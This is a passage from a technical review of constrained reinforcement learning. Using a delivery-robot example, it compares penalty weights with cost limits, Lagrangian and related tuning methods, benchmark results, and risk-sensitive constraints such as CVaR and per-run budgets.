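Economists have long debated a similar question about pollution. A government can tax each tonne of emissions, much as a penalty weight penalizes each close pass, or cap the total, as a limit does. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) starts from the point that, under the usual assumptions, every cap has a tax that produces the same result, and a planner needs exactly the same information to find the right value of either. Neither is therefore easier to set correctly, and the paper compares how much damage each does when the planner gets it wrong.

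His answer depends on two slopes. For the delivery robot, let c be the rate at which the reward given up to prevent one more close pass rises as the robot gets safer. Let b be the rate at which the harm from one more close pass rises as their number grows. The designer sets the weight or the limit so that, on average, the reward given up to prevent the last close pass equals the value of preventing it. Preventing a close pass then takes θ more reward than expected, where θ is zero on average.

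1. The best response is to prevent θ/(b + c) fewer close passes than planned.
2. With a fixed weight, the agent prevents θ/c fewer, which is too large a reduction.
3. With a fixed limit, the agent prevents as many as planned, which is too many.
4. The loss from missing the best response by an amount e is (b + c)e²/2. Averaging over θ, the advantage of the weight over the limit is

Δ = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

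where σ² is the variance of θ. The weight is better when c is larger than b, and the limit is better when b is larger than c. For example, let c be 2 and let θ be either 1 or −1.

| b | Ideal change when θ = 1 | Loss with a fixed weight | Loss with a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 fewer prevented | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1/6 fewer prevented | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The weight is better when each close pass does about the same harm as the last, because b is then close to zero. If the harm rises steeply around some level, as in Weitzman's example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, b is large and the limit is better. This supports both Ray and colleagues, who defend limits for requirements that saturate, and Ramirez and colleagues, who accept penalties for harms without a clear threshold.

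Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, because it makes both methods worse by the same amount. It does matter if the harm tends to be greatest when safety reduces performance most. In a dense crowd, for instance, the robot loses more time by keeping its distance, and a close pass may also be more likely to injure someone. A fixed weight would let the robot take more risks there, so Weitzman's analysis favours a limit in such cases.

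Weitzman also found that if the cost of preventing each extra unit of pollution hardly rises as the planner demands more, a slightly wrong tax produces far too much pollution or far too little. Cost curves made of a few straight pieces therefore tend to favour caps. The delivery robot's trade-off curve has this shape, and a small error in the penalty weight can quadruple the number of close passes. Weitzman had the impression that setting a price could be disastrous far more often than setting a quantity, and expected cautious planners to prefer quantities for that reason.

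Prices do better in his analysis when many separate producers share the burden. For example, a company's robots in two towns might have to prevent 200 close passes in total. Preventing one reduces reward by 1 unit in the first town and 4 in the second. If each town has its own limit that requires it to prevent 100, the company loses 500 units. With a single weight of 2 in both towns, the first town prevents all 200, if it can, and the company loses only 200 units. A single limit on the combined total would give the same result. Either way, the people of the second town get no protection, which they may reasonably consider unfair.

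The comparison with AI training is imperfect. Weitzman assumed that the planner cannot change a decision for some time, and noted that the problem disappears if the planner can adjust it continually. The choice between a limit and a penalty therefore matters less to a company that retrains its robots every night. The formula also assumes that somebody has already expressed harm and reward in the same unit, a judgement that many designers hope to avoid by setting a limit.

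A designer can also use both a weight and a limit. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a price combined with bounds on the quantity must do better than either alone, an idea he credits to Roberts and Spence. With λ = 1 and d = 2, for example, the delivery robot takes the walkway every time, whereas under the limit alone it would use its full allowance of two close passes. If close passes then tripled on every route, the robot would stay on the walkway under the weight alone, with three per delivery, but with the limit it would take the detour for a third of its deliveries. Using both protects against both kinds of error, but the designer has to choose two numbers.

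### Leaving the limit open

One way to avoid fixing the limit before training is to train a single policy for many limits. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy receives the remaining cost budget and a record of its past experience as inputs. It is trained on a range of CMDPs, with the aim of keeping the cost of each run within a given budget on unfamiliar tasks, without further changes to its parameters. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward target, so the user specifies both the budget and the target at deployment. The two may be incompatible. For example, no policy for the delivery robot can achieve a return of 10 with one close pass per delivery.

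This passes the decision from the developer to the user. An operator who knows the town may choose better than an engineer who has never been there, and can respond to a busy week without retraining anything. But an operator under pressure to deliver more parcels can raise the budget. A developer who caps the budget to prevent this still has to choose a limit.

Another approach is to compute the trade-off curve and then choose a point on it. Ramirez and colleagues note that solving the constrained problem for every limit reaches all the best compromises, including those that no fixed weight can find. On the delivery robot's curve, it is easy to see the bend at one close pass per delivery, where extra risk stops bringing much reward. Even two points can help. In one test in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy trained to seek reward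 earned about 0.34 at a cost of about 25. A policy trained to avoid cost earned about 0.3 at a cost of about 10, and few people who saw both results would choose the first policy.

A curve shows the return possible at each level of safety, but somebody still has to choose a point on it. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) illustrates why an algorithm cannot do this alone. Its method starts with a high cost limit and alternates between two steps. The first finds the highest return within the current limit, and the second finds the lowest cost that preserves that return and makes that cost the new limit. If the delivery robot starts with a limit of 4, the first step selects the shortcut, with a return of 10. The second step leaves the limit unchanged, because no safer policy has as high a return. The same would happen at every other point on the curve, where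 improving either return or cost makes the other worse.

Ma and colleagues therefore add a third step, which moves the limit towards a value that the designer wants. If the desired limit were 1 and each update covered half the remaining distance, the robot's limit would go from 4 to 2.5, then to 1.75, and so on. In their experiments on simulated robots, changing the limit this way during training led to higher rewards than standard methods achieved under the same final limit, which the designer still chose.

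A designer could also try to infer the limit from human behaviour. Ray and colleagues argue that techniques for learning a reward from human data would also work for safety costs, which could catch dangers that a designer forgets to list. For the delivery robot, the company might record its human couriers, find that they average 0.8 close passes per delivery, and adopt that as the limit. The couriers, and whoever selected them, would then have decided how much risk is acceptable without knowing it. It would also be unclear why they averaged 0.8. They might consider more close passes unacceptable, or they might have had no reason to hurry. If the company paid them by the parcel, they might have taken more risks than they thought right.

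The limit might also come from signals in the environment. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers agents that do not know their safety threshold in advance, such as a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws. At each step, the agent observes a noisy reading of the threshold for its current state and action. It averages the readings from recent episodes, including more episodes over time, so that it can follow changes without discarding too much information.

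The algorithm also calculates a margin of error around each average. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred times as many readings make it ten times smaller. Zuo and He write the constraint as a minimum level of safety, so a higher threshold is stricter. A pessimistic agent adds the margin to its estimate of the threshold, and an optimistic agent subtracts it. They prove that the total reward lost and the total violation of the constraint grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes in both cases, so the averages per episode shrink towards zero. The pessimistic agent tends to violate the constraint less but lose more reward than the optimistic one. These are theoretical results for problems with finitely many states and actions.

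The agent in this model estimates a threshold that already exists, so a legislature, a doctor or some other authority must have set it and made it observable. The designer also has to decide how cautious the agent should be while it is uncertain about the threshold. In Zuo and He's method, the designer does this by choosing a number τ between 0 and 1, based on their tolerance for risk. A value of 0 gives the pessimistic threshold and 1 gives the optimistic one.

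## Do methods that adjust the weight automatically remove the tuning?

Once a designer has chosen a limit, a program can search for the matching penalty weight while it trains the agent. The most common way is the **Lagrangian method**, which treats the weight as a Lagrange multiplier and corrects it after each round of training. The designer no longer sets the weight but must choose how strongly the program corrects it, and more elaborate versions of the method need further settings.

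### Raising and lowering the multiplier

The method starts with some multiplier λ, often zero, and repeats two steps:

1. Improve the policy on reward minus λ times safety cost, as if λ were a fixed penalty weight.
2. Measure the safety cost of the new policy and update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

The number η is the *step size*. When the agent exceeds the limit, λ rises and the next round of training puts more weight on safety. When the agent is below the limit, λ falls and the agent is freer to pursue reward. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for doing harm. With several limits, each has its own multiplier that responds to its own excess, so the designer doesn't have to search a grid of combined weights. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty is the special case with η = 0, in which λ stays at its starting value.

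Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of one close pass per delivery, η is 0.1, and the program finds the best route for the current λ in every round. At λ = 0 the best route is the shortcut, which has four close passes. That is three over the limit, so λ rises by 0.1 × 3 to 0.3. The shortcut remains the best route for any λ below 2/3, so the next two rounds raise λ to 0.6 and then 0.9. The walkway now scores 7.1 and the shortcut 6.4, so the robot switches to the walkway. The walkway meets the limit exactly, so λ stays at 0.9 and the robot keeps taking the correct route.

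The step size hardly matters in this case. The robot takes 23 rounds to reach the walkway with η = 0.01 and one round with η = 1. With η = 1.5, λ overshoots to 4.5 and the robot takes the detour for a round, but λ then falls to 3 and the robot returns to the walkway. The designer does not need to know that the acceptable weights lie between 2/3 and 4.

With a limit of 2, the best policy is a mixture of routes, and the method does not settle. The table shows four rounds with η = 1.

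| Round | λ | Best route | Close passes | Excess over the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Walkway | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Walkway | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Shortcut | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first three rounds then repeat forever. Their average matches the right mixture, as it did when the multiplier kept changing during use, but no single round has the right policy. An engineer who stops after round 4 and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that makes twice the permitted number of close passes. A larger step size can also reduce the reward. With η = 2.5, λ alternates between 0 and 5, and the robot alternates between the shortcut and the detour. It still averages 2 close passes, but its average reward is only 7 instead of 8.67.

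### Oscillation

Most programs change a policy in small steps, so these jumps become swings in reward and cost. The swings come from a delay. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.1, and the agent's cost in three successive rounds is 45, 35 and 25. The multiplier rises by 2, then by 1, then stays the same. So it is highest when the cost has just reached the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down. It starts to fall only after the cost drops below the limit, and by the time it is low enough, the cost may already be climbing back over the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this delay as a well-known weakness of Lagrangian methods.

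Szepesvári's post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, attributes part of the problem to the relative speed of the two updates. In his example, an agent has one state and two actions. The first action loses 1 unit of reward and the second loses nothing, but the agent must take the first at least half the time. The matching multiplier is 1. With any lower value, the agent does best by never taking the first action, and with any higher value, by always taking it.

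He simulated this problem twice, with step sizes that shrank as training went on. In the first simulation, the policy was the slow variable, with a step size of 1/k after k updates. The multiplier's step size was 1/√k, which is 100 times larger after 10,000 updates. The probability of the first action settled at one half, as it should. When he swapped the step sizes, the multiplier settled, but the policy kept swinging between always taking the first action and never taking it.

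A fast policy adapts fully to the current multiplier, and for almost every multiplier the best response in this problem is one of the two extremes. A slow policy cannot follow each change in the multiplier, which rises quickly when the agent takes the first action too rarely and falls quickly when the agent takes it too often. The policy therefore drifts towards the point where the two effects cancel.

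According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers that train constrained agents at two speeds update the multiplier more slowly than the policy. He suspects that researchers do this because it simplifies the analysis and lets them reuse existing reinforcement learning algorithms for the policy. One of his examples is a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar, which Spoor and colleagues credit with showing that such a scheme finds the correct multiplier. The multiplier can converge even when the policy does not, and Szepesvári disputes only Borkar's further suggestion that the policy converges too.

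His criticism matters most for tasks whose best policy has to randomise. With a limit of 1, the delivery robot settles on the walkway even though its policy adapts at once. He also had no complete proof that his own ordering works, and he was worried to see oscillations and slow convergence in such a simple example. The standard remedies he lists include averaging the policies from many rounds and adding a small extra penalty for violations.

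### Variants and the settings they add

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Chen Tessler and co-workers published in 2019, uses the same kind of multiplier update as the basic method, with neural networks for the policy and for the estimates of future reward. The designer has to set the step size and the starting multiplier.

**PID control** is a technique that engineers use in devices such as thermostats. Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel applied it to the multiplier in 2020 to damp the oscillations. As Spoor and colleagues present it, the program computes the multiplier afresh in each round k from three terms:

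λ = max(0, K_P × (J_c − d) + K_I × I_k + K_D × D_k)

- The *proportional* term responds to the present excess.
- The *integral* term uses I_k, the running total of past excesses, which cannot fall below zero. On its own, it does the same job as the basic update.
- The *derivative* term uses D_k, the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell.

In the earlier example with a limit of 25, setting K_I = 0.1 alone gives multipliers of 2, 3 and 3 as the cost falls from 45 to 35 to 25. Adding K_P = 0.1 changes them to 4, 4 and 3, so the multiplier rises sooner and falls as the cost approaches the limit. The derivative term can raise the multiplier even before a violation. If the cost climbs from 15 to 24 in one round, K_D = 0.1 adds 0.9. The designer now has to set K_I, K_P and K_D instead of one step size.

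Stooke and co-workers also accounted for the scale of the reward by rescaling the influence of the safety cost so that reward and cost affect the policy equally when λ = 1. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the influence of the cost also grows tenfold, so a given λ still sets the same balance between the two.

**Constrained Policy Optimization** (CPO), the 2017 method by Achiam and co-workers, calculates from scratch at each update how large a penalty will keep the next policy within the limit, rather than carrying a multiplier over from the previous round. The designer still sets the size of the *trust region*, the range of policies around the current one that an update may reach. Too large a region makes the method's estimates unreliable, and too small a region slows training. Each update also takes more computation than in a Lagrangian method.

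**Barrier methods** add a term that falls steeply as the agent approaches the limit from below. The usual choice is a logarithm:

maximise J_r + (1/t) × log(d − J_c)

The positive number t controls how close the agent gets to the limit. For the delivery robot with d = 2, the best policy under this objective stops 1.5/t short of the limit. With t = 3 the robot averages 1.5 close passes and earns 8.33, and with t = 30 it averages 1.95 and earns 8.63, compared with 8.67 for the best feasible policy. A higher t loses less reward but makes the objective change more abruptly near the limit. The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so training has to start from a feasible policy. Belouadah and co-workers mention this requirement as a drawback of IPO, a barrier method from 2020.

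**Exact penalty methods** charge the agent only for cost above the limit:

maximise J_r − κ × max(0, J_c − d)

The designer needs only a lower bound for the coefficient κ, because every value above the matching multiplier λ* gives the constrained solution. For the delivery robot with d = 2, any κ above 2/3 selects the right mixture, which no longer ties with other policies. With d = 0.5, κ must exceed 4. A designer who tightens the limit from 2 to 0.5 but leaves κ at 1 gets a robot that always takes the walkway, at twice the permitted cost. A very large κ avoids this mistake, but Belouadah and colleagues warn that large coefficients in P3O, an exact penalty method from 2022, can amplify errors in the estimates that guide training.

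Their own method, CSPO, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the multiplier and adds a temporary correction. In each round the program estimates how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the neural network. Suppose the cost is 10 above the limit. If moving the parameters by one unit changes the cost by 5, the nearest policy that meets the limit is about 2 units away. If it changes the cost by 50, that policy is only 0.2 units away, and a correction that suits the first case would badly overshoot. CSPO therefore trains the policy with this multiplier:

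λ + α × max(0, J_c − d) / s²

Here s is the sensitivity, 5 or 50 in the example, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the correction is meant to remove. The correction is zero when the agent meets the limit, so it does not change the solution that training is meant to find.

Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for robots that run or walk and α = 0.3 for navigation, and they acknowledge that the best value depends on the task. For designers who don't want to choose a value, they propose dividing the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit by the limit itself, up to a maximum of 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 35 gives α = 0.4.

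| Method | Main settings, besides the limit |
|---|---|
| Basic Lagrangian method, RCPO | Step size η and starting multiplier |
| PID control | K_P, K_I and K_D |
| CPO | Size of the trust region |
| Logarithmic barrier | t, and a feasible starting policy |
| Exact penalty | κ, which must exceed λ* |
| CSPO | Step size, starting multiplier and α |

### Comparisons on simulated robots

In 2019 Ray and colleagues compared several of these methods on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, always with a limit of 25. They ran each method three times in each environment and tuned the settings by hand. The table gives the results relative to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a constraint. TRPO is a similar algorithm. The last column gives the amount by which each method's cost exceeded the limit, as a share of the amount by which unconstrained PPO exceeded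 it.

| Method | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The simple Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit on average but lost much of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but most of the cost above the limit remained. This contradicted the original CPO paper, although Achiam worked on both. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors, which they thought mattered more in these harder environments. With the four-legged robot, unconstrained PPO learned to walk and do the tasks, but PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average return of zero. Setting a penalty weight too high by hand gives much the same result.

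Spoor and colleagues tested whether an automatic multiplier does as well as the best fixed one. For eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, they picked the fixed weight that best matched each of two limits. They chose from trade-off curves drawn from 25 weights, with ten runs per weight. They then compared these fixed weights with the basic update, which they call gradient ascent, and with PID control. Each cell below gives the average return, with the average cost in brackets.

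| Task | Limit | Fixed weight | Basic update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Drive to a goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Drive in a circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) |
| Running "half-cheetah" | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
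| Four-legged "ant" | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

No method was consistently best. Among the methods that met the limit, the basic update had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID control in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining combination, driving to a goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. The average cost exceeded the limit in four cases with the basic update and in seven each with PID control and the fixed weight. Some of these violations were tiny, and the results varied so much between runs that many of the differences may be due to chance.

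The fixed weights did poorly, even though finding them took 250 training runs per task. In the circle task, the agent trained with the chosen weight used less than a fifth of the allowance. Spoor and colleagues attribute one such miss to the smoothing they applied to noisy results before reading off the weight. A more thorough search would probably have found better weights, so the comparison somewhat understates what a fixed weight can do. It also shows how hard the right weight is to find, even though the researchers had removed one obstacle by rescaling the safety cost in every run, as Stooke and co-workers do.

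The automatic methods needed far less computation. A single run took about 23 hours on one processor core, so trying 25 weights once each would take about 575 core-hours. An automatic method needs one run for each limit and step size that the designer tries. But the sweep over weights produces the whole trade-off curve, which a designer could also use to choose the limit.

PID control was tested with only one group of settings, K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, so its derivative term played no part. The basic update had a step size of 0.035, 350 times K_I. In the goal task with a limit of 10, PID control ended with an excess of about 17. An excess of that size raises the integral term by only 0.0017 per round, or about 3 over the 1,750 rounds of training, so the multiplier may have moved too slowly.

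Results for PID control also differ widely between research groups. Belouadah and colleagues tested it on a similar goal task, also with a limit of 25, and their agents earned 6.4, while Spoor and colleagues' agents earned 24.7. The two groups' experiments may have differed in other ways, but a method that removed the need for tuning should not give such different results.

The comparison by Belouadah and colleagues covers CSPO and 11 other methods on nine tasks, with five runs of each and a cost limit of 25 throughout. CSPO's average cost was below the limit on all nine tasks. PPO with a basic multiplier exceeded the limit on four, two of them by less than one unit. The barrier method IPO exceeded it on eight, although it is designed to keep the agent within the limit.

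CSPO also had the highest return among methods that met the limit in the four navigation tasks. Its results on running robots were less consistent. On the half-cheetah, its return was about 2,008, compared with 2,798 for PID control and 2,871 for another method, FOCOPS, both of which stayed within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO and chose a separate α for each family of tasks, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

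### Is a bad step size better than a bad weight?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that with a poorly chosen step size, a method still solves the right problem, though badly, while a poorly chosen penalty weight makes it solve the wrong one. To illustrate, they trained a small model to sort 400 points into two classes. The model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, a constraint that conflicts with accuracy because only half the points belong to that class. They tried each of 20 values between 0 and 100 both as a fixed penalty weight and as the step size of a Lagrangian method.

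| Value | Average probability when used as a weight | Average probability when used as a step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 54% | 70% |
| 2.15 | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 95% | 70% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 70% |

None of the 20 values came within one percentage point of the target when used as a penalty weight, but 15 did when used as a step size. The other five step sizes, one of which was zero, changed the multiplier too slowly for the length of training. The successful Lagrangian runs classified 84% of the points correctly. The penalty weight that came closest to the target, 2.15, overshot it and classified 74% correctly.

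In a footnote, Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer grid might well contain a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. Nearly all the Lagrangian runs finished with a multiplier of about 1.83, which suggests where to look. The experiment therefore shows that the usable weights occupy a narrow range, not that none exist, whereas the Lagrangian method reached the same answer with step sizes from about 0.002 to 100. An engineer who had seen 54% at one weight and 75% at the next would also know to search between them.

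The test was easy for the Lagrangian method because the program could measure the constraint exactly at every step. A reinforcement learning program has to estimate the safety cost from a limited number of runs, and noise in the estimate makes the multiplier fluctuate. The basic update still failed on the one-variable cosine problem. Depending on the limit, it circled the answer or got stuck at one end of the range, and Ramirez and colleagues had to add a proportional term with a coefficient of 40. They acknowledge that such remedies add settings, and that having to tune these for each new problem discourages people from using constrained methods.

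Their distinction describes the two problems correctly. The step size is not part of the constrained problem, so changing it cannot change which policy is best. The engineer can also compare the result with the limit. If the agent's cost is 40 and the limit is 25, training has failed, and the engineer can try another step size without reconsidering what the agent should do.

However, the people who meet the robot are affected by its policy, not by the problem the engineer meant to solve. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of one close pass per delivery and a step size of 0.001, and training ends after 200 rounds. The multiplier has reached only 0.6, so the robot still takes the shortcut and makes four close passes per delivery. A fixed weight of 0.5 would have produced the same policy.

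The comparison between a step size and a weight also leaves out the limit. In a Lagrangian method, the limit determines which problem the program solves, as the weight does in the penalty method. If the designer of the delivery robot sets a limit of 4, the program will solve the wrong problem with any reasonable step size. Replacing the weight with both a limit and a step size is still a good exchange if the designer can set the limit from knowledge of the harm and if a wide range of step sizes works. The 20-value experiment supports the second condition for an easy problem.

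Adjusting the weight automatically adds little time to a run. Ramirez and colleagues measured about 5% more time on the classification task and under 2% more on their network-shrinking task. They had needed seven runs to find a suitable penalty weight for the network-shrinking task, and they cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in a single run.

### Violations during training

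An agent whose multiplier starts at zero first learns to ignore safety. In the worked example with a limit of 1 and a step size of η = 0.1, the robot takes the shortcut for three rounds before it switches to the walkway. If each round consists of 100 real deliveries, it passes too close to someone 1,200 times, when the limit would have allowed 300. With η = 0.01, it would make 9,200 close passes before switching, even though the final policy is the same.

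Starting with a higher multiplier, such as λ = 3, avoids this because the robot then takes the walkway from the first delivery. But the designer then needs a rough idea of the right weight, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Ramirez and colleagues consider any nonzero starting value as arbitrary as a penalty weight, though the updates can correct the starting value later.

Ray and colleagues propose judging the safety of training by the *cost rate*, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They concede that this measure cannot distinguish steady behaviour from large swings with the same average. They also note that agents that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering danger to learn about it, so a better multiplier update can reduce violations but not eliminate them.

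In tests on three running and walking robots, Belouadah and colleagues found that CSPO took an average of 2 to 7.5 training epochs to recover after exceeding the limit. Recovery was slower where the cost was most sensitive to changes in the policy, because CSPO takes more cautious steps there. These violations harm nobody in a simulator, but a company training a robot on real streets would have to decide whether it can accept them.

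A method can also meet the limit on average while some of the agents it trains exceed it, as Spoor and colleagues found across ten runs. They ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, for example 20 when the requirement is 25. The engineers would then have to choose a safety margin as well.

All these methods take the limit as given. Spoor and colleagues recommend limits for benchmark tasks, but those are meant for comparing algorithms, so the designer of a real robot still has to find a limit elsewhere.

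## What can a limit on expected cost fail to prevent?

An agent can meet a well-chosen limit exactly and still cause a disaster, because a standard CMDP limits only the expected cost. Suppose the limit is 1 per run and two policies earn the same reward. A steady policy incurs a cost of 1 in every run, while an erratic policy incurs 100 in 1% of runs and nothing in the others. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both are feasible and equally good solutions to the constrained problem.

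The two policies differ in their worst 5% of runs. The steady policy's average cost in those runs is still 1. The erratic policy's is 20, because 1% of all its runs cost 100 and the other 4% cost nothing.

A penalty on expected cost doesn't help. Each policy scores its return minus λ × 1, so the two tie at every weight.

A limit on expected cost restricts disasters to some extent. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality caps the share of runs that cost k or more at d/k. With d = 1, at most 1% of runs can cost 100 or more, and the erratic policy reaches that maximum. A designer who wanted at most one such run in 10,000 could lower d to 0.01, but that would also rule out the steady policy, whose cost of 1 may be harmless.

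*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an agent with two actions. Going left earns 1, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the run. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the paper's agent goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6, so a sixth of runs end with no damage, a third exceed 5 units, and about one in 38 reaches 20 or more. An agent that goes left exactly five times and then right causes 5 units in every run. Both agents earn 5 and cause 5 units of damage on average, so they are equally good solutions to the CMDP.

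### Limiting the worst runs

Let D be the total cost of a single run, so that the expected cost J_c is the average of D. A **chance constraint** limits how often D is too high:

P(D > b) ≤ α

The designer chooses the cost b above which a run counts as bad, and the largest acceptable probability α of a bad run. With b = 1 and α = 5%, the erratic policy is feasible, because only 1% of its runs cost more than 1. It becomes infeasible if α is 0.5%.

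**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) also takes account of how bad the bad runs are. It is the average cost over the worst share α of runs:

CVaR_α(D) = min over t of { t + E[max(0, D − t)] / α }

The best t is the cost at which the worst share begins. With α = 5%, the erratic policy has a best t of 0 and a CVaR of 0 + 1/0.05 = 20. The steady policy has a best t of 1 and a CVaR of 1. If the designer limits CVaR to 5, only the steady policy is feasible. With α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost, and as α shrinks, CVaR approaches the cost of the worst possible run.

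A third policy, which costs 10,000 in 0.01% of runs and nothing otherwise, shows what each measure leaves out.

| Measure | Steady | Erratic | 10,000 in 0.01% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a cost above 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Highest possible cost | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The third policy is a hundred times less likely than the erratic one to have a bad run, so it looks safer by that measure, but its bad runs are a hundred times worse. CVaR at 5% is the same for both. In the worst 0.01% of runs, the cost is 100 for the erratic policy and 10,000 for the third. But such runs occur only about once in 10,000 attempts, so an agent would need a great many runs to estimate that figure.

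Both measures need two numbers where a limit on expected cost needs one, and neither number is obvious. The right α for a chance constraint depends on the length of a run. If each delivery has a 1% chance of going badly, a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day has a 63% chance of at least one bad delivery each day. A regulator might well supply such a probability, leaving the designer nothing to tune. Otherwise, the designer has to decide how rare a disaster must be as well as how much cost to accept.

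### A penalty on whole runs

A penalty can distinguish the steady policy from the erratic one if it applies to each run's total instead of the average. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost so far to the state, so that the state shows when the agent is about to exceed b. A run loses λD if it exceeds b and nothing otherwise.

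With λ = 0, this is the problem without a constraint. With an infinite λ, no run may exceed b. For values in between, they prove that the best policy meets the chance constraint whenever

λ ≥ (best return with no constraint − best return when no run may exceed b) / (αb)

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten deliveries per shift and should exceed 20 close passes in at most 5% of shifts. Without a constraint, it takes the shortcut every time, for a return of 100. If it may never exceed 20, its best plan is three shortcuts and seven walkways, with 19 close passes and a return of 86. The bound is then 14/(0.05 × 20), or 14, far above the 2/3 at which the robot switches from the shortcut to the walkway under an ordinary penalty. This weight is sufficient but not the smallest that would work, and to calculate it the designer first has to solve both the unconstrained problem and the one where the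 robot may never exceed 20.

Jiang and colleagues also consider giving every run over b the same penalty. Each weight then gives the best policy for a chance constraint with some α, just as it did for some limit on expected cost, but the designer does not know which α beforehand. They prove a similar result for the expected excess, E[max(0, D − b)], which they call CVaR although it differs from the measure above.

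In practice, the weight λ starts at a chosen value and is multiplied by 0.95 whenever no recent run has exceeded b, so that the policy does not become too cautious. A floor keeps λ from falling indefinitely. The designer must still choose the starting weight and the floor.

### Limits that hold in every run

The strictest limit on a run's total allows no exceptions:

P(D ≤ b) = 1

Here the designer chooses only a budget, b. The erratic policy is infeasible for any budget below 100, however rare its bad runs are.

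A strict limit on each shift need not reduce reward much. Under an average limit of two close passes per delivery, the delivery robot takes the shortcut a third of the time and the walkway otherwise. If it chooses at random for each delivery, its reward averages 86.7 per ten-delivery shift, but it exceeds 20 close passes in 44% of shifts. With a strict limit of 20 per shift, its reward is 86 every time. The difference is so small because the number of close passes on each route never varies. If the walkway usually had none but occasionally had five, the robot would have to plan for five on every walkway trip to stay within the strict limit.

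A policy that depends only on the current situation cannot make good use of such a budget. In the two-action example from Castellano and colleagues, suppose the budget is five units of damage per run. An agent that goes left with the same positive probability every time might go left six times in a row, so the only feasible policy of this kind always goes right and earns nothing. The best policy goes left five times and then right, which requires the agent to track the damage it has done.

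Adding the remaining budget, k, to the state solves this. It starts at the full budget and falls by one with each unit of damage. The agent can then follow a fixed rule of going left if k is above zero and right otherwise. Castellano and colleagues prove that adding k alone is always enough to match the return of the best policy with a full memory of the run. Adding k resembles adding the multiplier to the state, but k keeps every run within its limit, not just the long-run average.

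Adding k to the state makes the problem larger. With a budget of 25, k has 26 possible values, so an environment with 100 states grows to 2,600. With two separate budgets of 25, it grows to 67,600. If costs can take any value, k can too, and a table can no longer list every state. Jiang and colleagues instead train neural networks that receive the accumulated cost as an extra input. The network then has to learn how to act in the same place with different amounts of budget left.

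Castellano and colleagues reduce the search by calculating the smallest budget, k*, with which each action is safe:

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

The damage is 1 if moving to s′ can cause damage, and 0 otherwise. The maximum corresponds to the worst luck, and the minimum to the best choices afterwards. An action is allowed only if k is at least k*. The designer can also rule out any budget below the smallest k* at the start, because no policy can guarantee staying within such a budget.

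The formula depends only on which events can happen, not on how likely they are, so the agent needs relatively little data. If every possible event has a probability of at least μ, then (1/μ) × log(2S²A/δ) trials of each action in each state are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,430 trials of each action in each state. If the rarest event is a danger with a probability of one in 10,000, the number rises to about 143,000. The result assumes that the agent can try any action in any state on demand, which is possible in a simulator but not on a street.

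### Limits at every step

A budget for a whole run still lets the agent spend everything in one dangerous moment. A limit at every step prevents this:

P( c(s_t, a_t) ≤ τ_t ) = 1 for every step t

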